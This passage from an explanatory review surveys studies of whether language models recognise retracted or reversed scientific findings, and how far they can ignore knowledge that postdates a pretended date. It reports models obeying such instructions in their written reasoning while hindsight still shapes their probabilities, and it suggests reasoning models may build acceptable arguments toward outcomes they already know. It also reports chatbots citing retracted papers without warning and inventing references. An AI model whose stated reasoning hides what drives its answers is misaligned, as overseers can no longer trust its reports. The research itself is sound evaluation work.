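None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Two other papers mistakenly had retraction notices in place of abstracts and scored barely above one star, so the model could evidently respond to a retraction notice when given one.

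Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were favourable, with 44% rating the claim true, 10% consistent with research, and 13% partly true. Another 23% rated it false, unsupported or not established. One claim was that a particular species was the earliest known cheetah, although its only fossil was a forgery and the paper had been retracted in 2012. The answers were more cautious on some health claims. Every answer about three COVID-19 claims expressed doubt, which may reflect extra safeguards on that subject.

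The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without similar claims from sound papers for comparison. Some of the 61 claims, such as one about Aβ*56, may be true, so a favourable answer was not necessarily a mistake.

### Medical verdicts that changed

*Facts Fade Fast* examined changed conclusions instead of retracted papers. Its questions come from the reviews of Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers and appraises the studies on a medical question. Cochrane updates many of its reviews when new studies appear. The researchers collected the abstracts of reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objectives into a question and sorted the review's conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators checked 100 of them and found 92% of the verdicts correct.

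Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. These make up MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked every one by hand. One is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2011 review called for larger trials, while the 2019 review found that the drugs may help, though perhaps only slightly.

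| Verdict | Questions with this earlier verdict | Questions with this latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

Almost half of the 512 questions in MedChangeQA began without enough evidence for an answer, so the change was often a first answer rather than a reversal. Reviewers withdrew a favourable verdict in at most 152, and some of those verdicts may only have changed to uncertain. The dataset therefore mainly tests whether a model is up to date, and a tester who wanted reversals would have to pick them out.

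Eight models answered the questions from memory: GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek V3, OLMo 2 13B and two smaller medical models. The researchers scored the answers to the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed twice, once against the earlier verdicts and once against the latest. Six models agreed slightly more with the earlier verdicts, while Llama and OLMo agreed more with the latest.

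*Facts Fade Fast* concludes that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge, but the scores are weak evidence for this. A program choosing at random among the three verdicts would have a macro F1 of about 33 out of 100 and would pick the outdated verdict a third of the time. The models scored between 26 and 35 against the latest verdicts and gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, so they mostly didn't know the answers. The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge, because they often referred to reviews that were many years old.

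To find out where outdated answers might come from, the researchers searched the training data of OLMo 2, the only one of the eight models whose training data is fully public, for the title of every review in MedRevQA. Older reviews generally appeared more often, presumably because websites and later papers had had longer to mention them. A model that sees the old conclusion more often may learn it better. This mechanism is plausible, but the search counted titles and did not link particular wrong answers to particular passages. OLMo 2 was also one of the two models that favoured the newer verdicts, whereas under this explanation it should have favoured the older ones.

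When the researchers added the abstract of the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, the scores of five models rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best score was still only 42.

Models may also endorse old advice because they tend to agree with whatever a prompt contains. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, gave seven models invented patient cases paired with HIV or diabetes advice that was either current or altered and labelled as outdated. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only about 40% of the altered advice. Wu and colleagues had written the altered versions themselves, so the models could not have remembered most of them as past practice. Adding retrieved guidance made two of the smaller models worse at rejecting bad advice.

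### Assistants that can search

A search-based assistant can find a retraction that the model never learned about, but the warning often doesn't reach the user.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) reports a test of nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, conducted between June and September 2025. For each paper, the researchers requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 performed best, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 of the 15 papers, followed by Claude with 7. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed specifically for research, did so for none. SciSpace's topic overviews included a retracted paper without warning in 8 of 15 cases.

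Hammer suggests that the research tools rely on rarely updated databases. The test did not ask about the status of any sound papers, so a tool that labeled every paper retracted would have passed that part. It also counted vague answers such as "heavily criticized" as wrong.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used 93 retracted papers on stem cells to test three chatbots, asking each which study had reached a given conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and pointed out the retraction in more than 60% of those cases. Grok 3 relied on a retracted paper 69 times and gave a warning 32 times. DeepSeek-v3 would have ranked first on a test that only counted citations to retracted work, because it used a retracted paper only once, but it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

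The librarian aarontay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, tried to find out where the warnings go missing. "Retrieval augmented generation" means that a system first searches for documents and then passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. He compared a famous retracted paper with one that almost nobody had discussed:

- Ai2 Scholar QA described the famous retraction but missed the quiet one. It seemed to depend on what later papers had written about the study.
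- Undermind missed the famous one and caught the quiet one. It noticed a retraction only when its database had the word "RETRACTED" in the title.
- The "deep research" modes of OpenAI and Google, which search the general web, caught both.

Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but they show how a warning can fail to reach the user. The database may not contain the warning. Fletcher and Stevenson found that OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, had not marked 7.5% of the articles that the Retraction Watch database listed as retracted. The language model may also omit a warning that the database does contain, as happened with two of the tools that aarontay tried.

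Models can also fail to flag retractions in uploaded files. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised a retracted paper from a PDF without comment, even when its pages were stamped "RETRACTED". MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that when SciSpace's chat feature was asked whether a paper had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

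Deleting one claim from a trained model is difficult, so the practical remedy is to check every cited paper against a list of retractions before showing the answer. Some tools, such as Scopus AI, remove retracted papers from their results. This prevents bad citations, but a user who has already heard of the finding won't learn that it was retracted.

Few of these studies measured errors in both directions:

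| Test | Systems | Retractions missed | False alarms on sound papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall | 3 offline models | 82–88% | About 0.06% |
| Fletcher and Stevenson | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| Metze's study, from Retraction Watch | 21 chatbots | More than half | Almost 18% (Boldt), about 4.5% (namesakes) |
| Yao and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 | Over a third and over half of the retracted papers used | 0 of 20 |
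| Hammer | 9 free tools | At least 7 of 15 papers not handled fully correctly | Not measured |

### What may have changed by late 2026

All of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the failures reported for search-based chatbots are probably the most out of date. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots on same-day news, and the best chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A chatbot that can find a news story within hours should usually find a retraction notice when a user asks about one. Thelwall's findings should stay accurate longer for models working offline, because better search doesn't help those models.

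No published study appears to have measured how often the strongest models of late 2026 recognise retractions, but limited evidence suggests that chatbots still fail to mention them when users don't ask. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT in October for trustworthy research on two topics. It recommended a paper on soy labels and taste that had been retracted in 2017 and a paper on a protein that regulates the immune system that had been retracted in 2024 for falsified data, with no warning about either. McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the model version, and two questions are too few to establish a failure rate.

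Newer tests should also record how often a model says it doesn't know a paper's status. Suppose two models each recognise 20 of 100 retractions. For the other 80, the first guesses "not retracted" and the second says it doesn't know. They have the same knowledge, but the second is much safer to use. However, even a model that usually says when it doesn't know may not realise it is guessing if it has only seen a paper cited as valid.

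### Looking up a verdict and reaching one

Every research assistant should check for retractions, but this would miss many reversals. For example, researchers stopped believing in a large ego-depletion effect because of failed replications, not retractions. *Dead Science Walking* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked in 2026 for ways to improve self-control. If its search returned mainly the older studies and reviews, the evidence would look consistent and favourable, and the AI could propose ego depletion as a promising new direction. The paper does not test this risk on a real system.

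Finding the right status is also weak evidence that a model could have doubted the claim earlier. An assistant with web search can report that *Science* retracted the arsenic paper in 2025. To doubt the paper in December 2010, it would have had to do something like Redfield's phosphate calculation, and finding a retraction notice doesn't test whether it can do that.

The status question can still help detect hindsight in a backtest. Before asking a model to judge a paper as of 2010, a tester can ask in a separate conversation what later happened to the paper. If the model answers correctly, its criticisms of the paper may come from hindsight. An answer that nothing happened doesn't rule this out, because Thelwall's models may have answered "no" based only on the abstract. It would be safer to ask in several ways, including by author and topic, and to treat any correct detail about the outcome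 as a sign that the model has been exposed to it.

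## Asking a model to ignore what happened later

The easiest backtest to run needs only a prompt. A tester tells a current model that today is December 2003 and that it must not use anything published later, then asks how likely the claim about 5-HTTLPR is to hold up. If models could ignore later publications, every documented reversal would be a usable test item, and testers could try each new model on the day of its release.

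A plausible answer doesn't show that a model has ignored what happened later. A careful reader in 2003 might have given the claim about a 20% chance. A model that answers 2% and mentions failed replications is clearly using later knowledge, but a model that answers 20% may be using it too, because it was trained on many later accounts of what a sensible reader should have thought in 2003.

### What an instruction can suppress

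*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested how well models follow an instruction to ignore later events on three kinds of question. Some asked for a plain fact, such as who was US president at the pretend cutoff date. Others asked what a word meant, such as "TikTok" in 2010, when it meant only the sound of a clock. The rest had answers that a later event could affect, but didn't mention that event. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 had to predict the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The right answer was 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021.

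Across DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the instruction worked for about 82.5% of the facts and 70% of the word meanings, but for only 19.2% of the indirect questions. Judging an old scientific claim is most like an indirect question such as the Olympics one, because the prompt describes the original study and the model has to ignore later replications that it doesn't mention.

Even a high success rate on these questions would be weak evidence that a model can ignore later events. The factual and indirect questions offered two options, and a model passed if it switched its answer after receiving the instruction. A model can use the fact that the Games took place in 2021 to rule out that year and pass by choosing the other. This shortcut doesn't work for estimating a fair probability, because the fact that a claim was later overturned doesn't show whether a good estimate in 2003 was 20%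 or 60%.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used material closer to science. It gave three models a date and a computer-science keyword and asked for notable papers published earlier that year. None of the five prompt styles tested brought the leakage rate below 38%, and for GPT-4o it never fell below 80%. Many of these errors may be confusion about dates rather than hindsight, since a model can learn a paper's content without learning the month it was published.

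A longer gap between the pretended date and the event seems to help. In another task, the same researchers asked for the dates of unexpected events such as shipwrecks. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o revealed the date 67.3% of the time when the pretended date was a week before the event, but 12.1% when it was a year before. Most scientific reversals take years, so knowledge of them might be easier to keep out of a model's answers. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro still revealed the date 86.1% of the time when the gap was a year.

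### Pretended and real ignorance compared

Forecasting questions allow a more direct test, because a model cannot know the outcome of an event that happened after its training cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to compare pretended ignorance with real ignorance. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

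The answers to 201 of the questions became known before all nine models' training cutoffs, so every model could have learned them. The answers to the other 276 became known after all of the cutoffs, so no model could have. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. They asked each question three times and averaged the probabilities. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

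The models did much better on questions whose outcomes they could have learned. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores, leaving about 0.07 on average. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that elections and wars receive so much coverage that models learn their outcomes especially well.

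The newer questions might have been harder, so they also checked the forecasts that people on Metaculus had made in the first two weeks of each question. These had nearly the same Brier score on the older questions (0.232) as on the newer ones (0.243). The models scored 0.11 and 0.24 in the same comparison. That gap of 0.13 is nearly twice the 0.07 that remained after the instruction, so these scores are probably from models that were not given the instruction.

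The human scores don't correct for how far ahead the model has to forecast. A model that fully obeyed the instruction would be forecasting from January 2023. The older questions were resolved within about sixteen months of that date, and the newer ones at least two years after it. Forecasts usually get worse with distance, so even an obedient model could score lower on the newer questions. People on Metaculus didn't have this problem, because they made their forecasts when each question opened. Some of the remaining 52% may therefore not come from leaked knowledge.

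### Reasoning that looks clean

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal leakage. Li and colleagues had the models reason step by step, then used GPT-4o to search the reasoning for anything that nobody could have known before 2023. Human annotators agreed with its classifications on 94% of a sample of 36. With the date instruction, more than 98% of the reasoning on the older questions contained no visible reference to later events, yet the models still did better on those questions.

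The leak becomes clear only over many questions, when the forecasts are consistently better than they would be without knowledge of the outcomes. Single examples are less persuasive. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough guide, and answered 4%. That is closer to the outcome than 10–20%, but a sensible forecaster in 2023 could also have said 4%.

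In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much leaked knowledge appears in models' stated reasons. They split the reasons into single claims, checked whether each was knowable at the pretended date, and weighted each by its contribution to the forecast, which they found by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. With only an instruction about the date, leaked claims made up 5.2% of the weighted total for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions whose answers the models could not have learned, the figures were between 0.2% and 0.6%.

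They also had the models review their own reasons. Qwen's leaked share fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score worsened only from 0.195 to 0.201, and the other two models' scores barely changed. Either the visible leaks had little effect, or the models kept using the same knowledge without writing it down. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it examines only what a model writes.

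Li and colleagues also found larger gaps in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering:

| Prompt, with the date instruction | Gap for 3 reasoning models | Gap for 6 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Reason step by step | 0.097 | 0.067 |

Their explanation is that training rewards these models both for correct answers and for reasoning that follows instructions. A model that already knows the outcome could then learn to build an acceptable argument that leads to it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and three models are too few to be sure that their training caused the difference.

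Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 passed at least 70% of the indirect questions, while DeepSeek-V3 passed at most 15%. Both results could be right, because a model that reasons well can work out that people in 2018 expected the Olympics to be held in 2020, even if its knowledge of outcomes still influences its probabilities.

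### Why a before-and-after gap is hard to interpret

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from before and after a training cutoff are not enough to determine how much a model has gained from leakage. The scores also depend on skill and on what they call recency, meaning legitimate background knowledge that is freshest near the cutoff. For example, a model trained up to September 2024 may have information about the state of a war that month, which helps it much more with a question about October than with one about the following summer. Its forecasts will therefore be less accurate for later events even if it has memorized no outcomes.

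Zhang and Stadie showed this with five leading models, using only questions whose answers came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have remembered an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to a human crowd. The usual check would have wrongly indicated leakage in all four. When they tested the five models on the same short period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017.

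The proof starts from a simple equation:

observed error = honest error − leakage

The honest error is the error the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the observed error is the honest error. Before the cutoff, a tester sees only the honest error minus the leakage, and doesn't know either one. If the observed error is 0.10, the honest error could be 0.10 with no leakage, 0.25 with leakage of 0.15, or anything up to 1 with leakage of 0.90. Asking more questions would make the estimate of 0.10 more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

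The top of the range is absurd, because it describes a model that, without hindsight, would have been certain and wrong every time. A tester can reasonably rule out much of the range, but only by making an assumption that doesn't come from the scores. Equal scores before and after the training cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage either, because the older questions could be harder, with leakage making up the difference.

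Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about economic forecasts. Once a model has seen the real figures, a good "forecast" could come from either skill or memory. They also found that telling models to ignore everything after a past date did not stop them from accurately recalling later figures.

### Two models on the same questions

Li and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1 has a cutoff in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 has one around the end of the year, so only DeepSeek could have known the answers. DeepSeek scored better, with a Brier score of 0.136 compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference.

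Recency would explain the difference if the models had been free to use everything they knew, but they were supposed to use nothing from after 2022. DeepSeek had probably read about October and November 2024, which would have helped even where it had not read the outcome. Whether it used this background or the outcomes themselves, it was not following the instruction. The comparison also avoids the problem of distance, because both models forecast the same events from the same pretended date.

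To check whether DeepSeek was better at forecasting in general, Li and colleagues also tested both models on questions whose answers neither could have known. DeepSeek scored 0.23, slightly worse than GPT-5.1's 0.21. It was well ahead only when it could have known the answers and GPT-5.1 could not. This is good evidence that the instruction failed, but weaker evidence of how large the leak was, because it comes from one pair of models built by different companies, and the main text gives no margin of error.

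Zhang and Stadie's objection applies more strongly to the 52% figure, because that figure comes from comparing different questions before and after the cutoffs. They found gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 in models that could not have known the outcomes, almost as large as the 0.07 gap that Li and colleagues found after the instruction. The two studies used different questions, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong. But a tester should not treat 52% as the share of hindsight that remains after an instruction.

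### Two ways to measure the leak

Zhang and Stadie propose two remedies that each add outside information. One uses the training cutoff. A model's ability to predict outcomes it hasn't seen should change gradually from month to month, whereas its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If its errors jump at that date, the size of the jump measures the leakage there. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. It assumes that the cutoff date is correct and that nothing else, such as the kind of question, changes suddenly then. The jump can also understate the leakage, because text about the last few weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training data.

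Li and colleagues report such jumps at each model's own cutoff, about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. But they used quarterly averages, and a steep but gradual decline can look like a jump with only a few points.

The other remedy uses a second, older model whose training data predates all the outcomes. Suppose the model under test has an error of 0.12 on questions with outcomes before its cutoff and 0.20 on those with outcomes after it, a rise of 0.08. On the same questions, the older model's error rises by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two rises, 0.05, so the first model's corrected error before its cutoff is 0.17. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without leakage both errors would have risen by the same amount.

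The older model has to benefit from recent knowledge as much as the newer one does, but it doesn't have to be equally good. A weak model may gain so little from recent knowledge that its error hardly changes, and the comparison then overstates the leak. Zhang and Stadie showed this with Qwen3.5. The estimated leak was 0.055 when they compared it with the very weak GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not significantly above zero when they compared it with GPT-5, a closer match.

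They also tested their methods on a leak they had created. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except for invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, which gave the real outcomes to only one copy. Scores on a question improved with the number of reports that stated its outcome, by about 0.01 with one report and 0.06 with 64. The method based on the cutoff detected the leak, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average of 0.024.

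Part of the excess arose because 83% of the reported outcomes were "no". The copy that read them became more inclined to answer "no" to everything, which lowered its scores on later questions and made its scores on earlier ones look better by comparison. Similarly, a model that has read a lot about failed replications might come to doubt every claim, and its scores on reversals would improve even if it remembered none of the particular claims.

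When Zhang and Stadie applied the methods to ordinary forecasts by commercial models, they found a significant jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models after comparing them with GPT-5. These tests could reliably detect only leaks of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 or more, so they may have missed smaller ones. The models also weren't asked to answer as if they were in the past, so the results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues.

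Neither remedy suits old scientific reversals well. The claim about 5-HTTLPR lost support over about a decade, long before the training cutoff of any current model, so there is no jump to look for. A clean comparison model would have to be trained only on text from before the claim lost support. No model from that time could assess a genetics paper, so researchers would have to train a new one.

### Which claims gain most from hindsight

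Zhang and Stadie's rule for how much a partial memory improves a score takes only a few lines to derive. Let h be the probability that the model would honestly give, y the outcome (1 if the claim held up, 0 if it fell), and w the share of the outcome signal that the model uses. The stated probability p then lies somewhere between the honest forecast and the truth:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives the model's remaining error:

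p − y = (1 − w)(h − y)

The squared error is therefore (1 − w)² times the honest squared error. The inflation is the part that has disappeared:

inflation = (h − y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest error × w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecast would give a claim a probability of 0.8. If the claim was later overturned, that forecast's squared error is 0.64. With w = 0.5, hindsight lowers the model's forecast to 0.4 and its error to 0.16, a reduction of 0.48. If the claim held up, the honest forecast's error is only 0.04, and the same w reduces it by 0.03.

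| Share of the signal used (w) | Error removed if the claim fell | Error removed if it held up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

In this example, hindsight helps sixteen times as much on the reversal as on the control claim. It helps most on surprising reversals that people have discussed widely, such as ego depletion as of 2010, because the surprise makes the honest error large and the discussion makes the outcome easy to recall. It helps much less when the reversed claim looked doubtful from the start. A model that, without hindsight, would have given the arsenic paper a 10% chance of holding up has an honest error of 0.01, so hindsight can hardly improve its score.

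Hindsight lowers a credulous model's error more than a careful one's. Suppose that, without hindsight, a careful model would have given the claim about 5-HTTLPR a probability of 0.2 and a credulous model would have given it 0.8. Because the claim later failed, their squared errors would be 0.04 and 0.64. If hindsight moves each probability halfway to the correct answer of 0, the errors fall to 0.01 and 0.16. The credulous model then does better than a constant answer of 50%, which has an error of 0.25, so hindsight hides the credulity that the test is meant to detect.

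The formula assumes that a memory always pulls the forecast towards the truth, and the example uses the same w for both outcomes. The experiment with the two copies supports the general pattern. In the copy that had read the outcomes, the hardest fifth of the questions gained 0.128 at the highest dose, and the easiest fifth gained 0.010. But the model used only about 0.16 of the signal on the hardest questions, compared with roughly 0.5 on the easier ones, so a calculation with a single average w will overstate the gain for very surprising outcomes.

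### Making the model recall its date

If a plain instruction is too weak, a better prompt might help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests two short additions. Before answering, the model either states in a sentence that its knowledge ends at the given date, or recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years. Doing both, in that order, generally worked best.

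They tested these prompts on the indirect questions from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, scoring an answer as correct only if it was right for the pretended date:

| Model | Plain instruction | With both additions | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 58.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 66.4% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 70.2% | 22% |

The additions removed between about a fifth and a third of the failures, which is useful, but at least three in ten answers were still wrong. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning often lowered the success rate, from 50.5% to 25.1% for GPT-4o, for example. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads a model to recall facts from after the date.

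The improvement was larger on a second test, where Llama had to say whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred while pretending the date was zero to nine years before the event. Success rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer under a pretended date was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have got full marks. Testing caution only on claims that were later overturned has the same flaw.

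Both tests measure whether models follow instructions, but not whether their forecasts are free of hindsight. Asai and colleagues didn't check whether their prompts narrow the gap that Li and colleagues found. The results on clean reasoning are a reason for caution, because models can follow an instruction in what they write while later information still improves their probabilities.

Having the model recall dated facts could still be useful in a test of scientific caution, since a grader can check that each fact predates the as-of date. But a model with hindsight, like a person, could list only the facts that fit the outcome.

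### A check with a false date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a way to detect disobedience without questions from after the training cutoff. They gave a model the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation for May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. A second prompt kept the figures and the instruction but gave "today" as February 2030. A model that obeys has the same information both times, so its forecasts should be the same.

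They repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all gave significantly different forecasts for the real and false dates on interest rates, inflation and growth. A model might also respond to the date itself, perhaps because it associates 2030 with a different kind of economy. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by changing the false date, which mostly produced smaller differences than those between the real and false dates.

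The method would need changing for scientific claims. A model can use the date in an economic forecast to recall the outcome, but in a question about 5-HTTLPR it can use the gene's name, so a false date would not hide the outcome. The tester would have to change the name as well, but then the model could no longer use legitimate knowledge about the gene from before 2003. Disguises can also fail. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models worked out hidden names and dates in economic data from very little context.

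### From events to scientific claims

The main experiments used forecasting questions about events, so applying their results to scientific claims is an inference. A scientific claim may lose support over many years, leaving papers on both sides in a model's training data, whereas an election has one result on a known date, which later texts report consistently.

Li and colleagues' results differed between subjects, possibly because some events received more coverage than others. If instructions to ignore later events fail most often for heavily covered events, famous reversals such as ego depletion should give results like those for geopolitics, and most of the 396 medical reversals should give results like those for the business questions. The instructions might then work tolerably well for obscure trials. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, and the explanation based on coverage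 is only a hypothesis.

For some retracted papers, remembering what came later could make a model's answer worse, because most later citations treat the papers as valid. Suppose a model would give such a paper's claim a probability of 0.8 without the influence of those citations, but they raise its answer to 0.96. Because the claim did not hold up, the model's squared error rises from 0.64 to 0.92. A tester who assumed that later knowledge always improves a score would conclude that the model is more credulous than it is.

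## Removing later knowledge from models and searches

If a model can't reliably ignore what happened later, researchers can instead withhold that information. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a Forethought essay on how AI could improve human judgement, Lukas Finnveden suggests training capable models only on old data and testing them on what came next. Ideally, he writes, a model would have seen nothing from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300. Researchers could then learn which kinds of reasoning work well for long-range forecasts without waiting decades for the outcomes. With a model trained only on text up to December 2003, they could test how it assesses the 5-HTTLPR paper without the evidence published after that date.

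### Practical problems with old data

Finnveden calls this kind of test "past-casting" and expects several difficulties:

- Researchers need to know when each text was written. They can look for it in old copies of the web, check its metadata or have a model guess, but none of these methods is fully reliable.
- Websites update articles without changing the date, so a page from 2003 may contain a sentence from 2015.
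- Training on all data in chronological order could produce a model for every year, but developers normally mix old and new text, and a fixed order might make the model worse. Developers may also want to repeat the data, which conflicts with finishing 2003 before starting 2004.
- Old text is scarce. For a cutoff a century or more ago, most of the training data would have to be synthetic, meaning that other models write it, and those models could include what they know about the present.

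He adds that the dating doesn't have to be perfect. Mistaking an old text for a new one only wastes some data. Mistaking a new text for an old one may be harmless if the text is hard to recognise as new, because such a text probably reveals little about the present. This second point is less reassuring for science, because a statistics textbook from 2015 might mention no recent events, yet its advice on small samples could reflect a decade of failed gene studies.

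### A model that stops in 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe one of the most careful attempts so far. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters (numbers adjusted in training). They trained it on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard Library's collections. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other details added by modern archives.

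Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions, because the examples usually come from present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues built their example answers from passages written before 1913, using only words from the passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

To find out whether later knowledge had slipped in anyway, they took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how improbable each model found a description of the event. For the historical models, events after the cutoff were generally more surprising, while a modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise. They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. These are the results for the versions trained to answer questions, counting only answers with the right year and some correct information that was not in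 the question:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The excellent scores in the last column are weak evidence that most of these models are free of leaks. They recall so few of the events they were supposed to learn that they would fail to recall a leaked event even if they had read about it. Talkie's zero is stronger evidence, because Talkie recalled a third of the earlier events. But Talkie has also correctly named who was US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff, so a nearly perfect score on this test doesn't rule out leaks.

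Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series. The library catalogue had dated each series by the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. Models built for scientific backtests will probably have the same problem, because most of the evidence is in journals, which are also long-running series.

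### Models with a cutoff near 2003

Most other historical models have cutoffs much too early for modern reversals. Ranke-4B, built by economic historians, comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The best candidates come from finance, where researchers want to test market forecasts without hindsight. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, so at least one model should have a cutoff close to 2003. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters. There appears to be no published test of how these models judge scientific claims.

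TypewriterLM and Talkie may not be able to follow the papers they would be tested on. The 5-HTTLPR paper, for example, requires a reader to follow a regression with an interaction term and notice that its results all come from the same people. On hard school science questions, where guessing would get about 25% right, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%. The modern Qwen3-4B scored 51.6% despite being smaller than both, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. Unfamiliar language explains part of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which still left Qwen well ahead.

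A model whose training text ends in 2003 would at least have modern English and genetics papers to learn from. But much of what makes current models good at reading is hard to reproduce with a clean cutoff. They learn from far more text, much of it recent, and then from examples and feedback from other current models. Talkie and GPT-1900 both had help from modern models at this second stage, which may have taught them modern ways of reasoning that a quiz about later events wouldn't detect.

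A weak 2003 model might give the gene claim a 50% chance only because it can't interpret the paper. Even if its estimate were good, that would show little about the far stronger assistants scientists use now. A family of models with yearly cutoffs is more useful for measuring hindsight. Suppose the 2003 version gives a set of reversed claims an average probability of 40%, and the 2020 version, given the same documents, gives them 15%. If both versions give matched control claims about 60%, later text has probably lowered the probabilities for the reversed claims in particular. If the probabilities for the controls fell just as far, the 2020 version only gives lower probabilities in general.

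### Deleting a claim from a finished model

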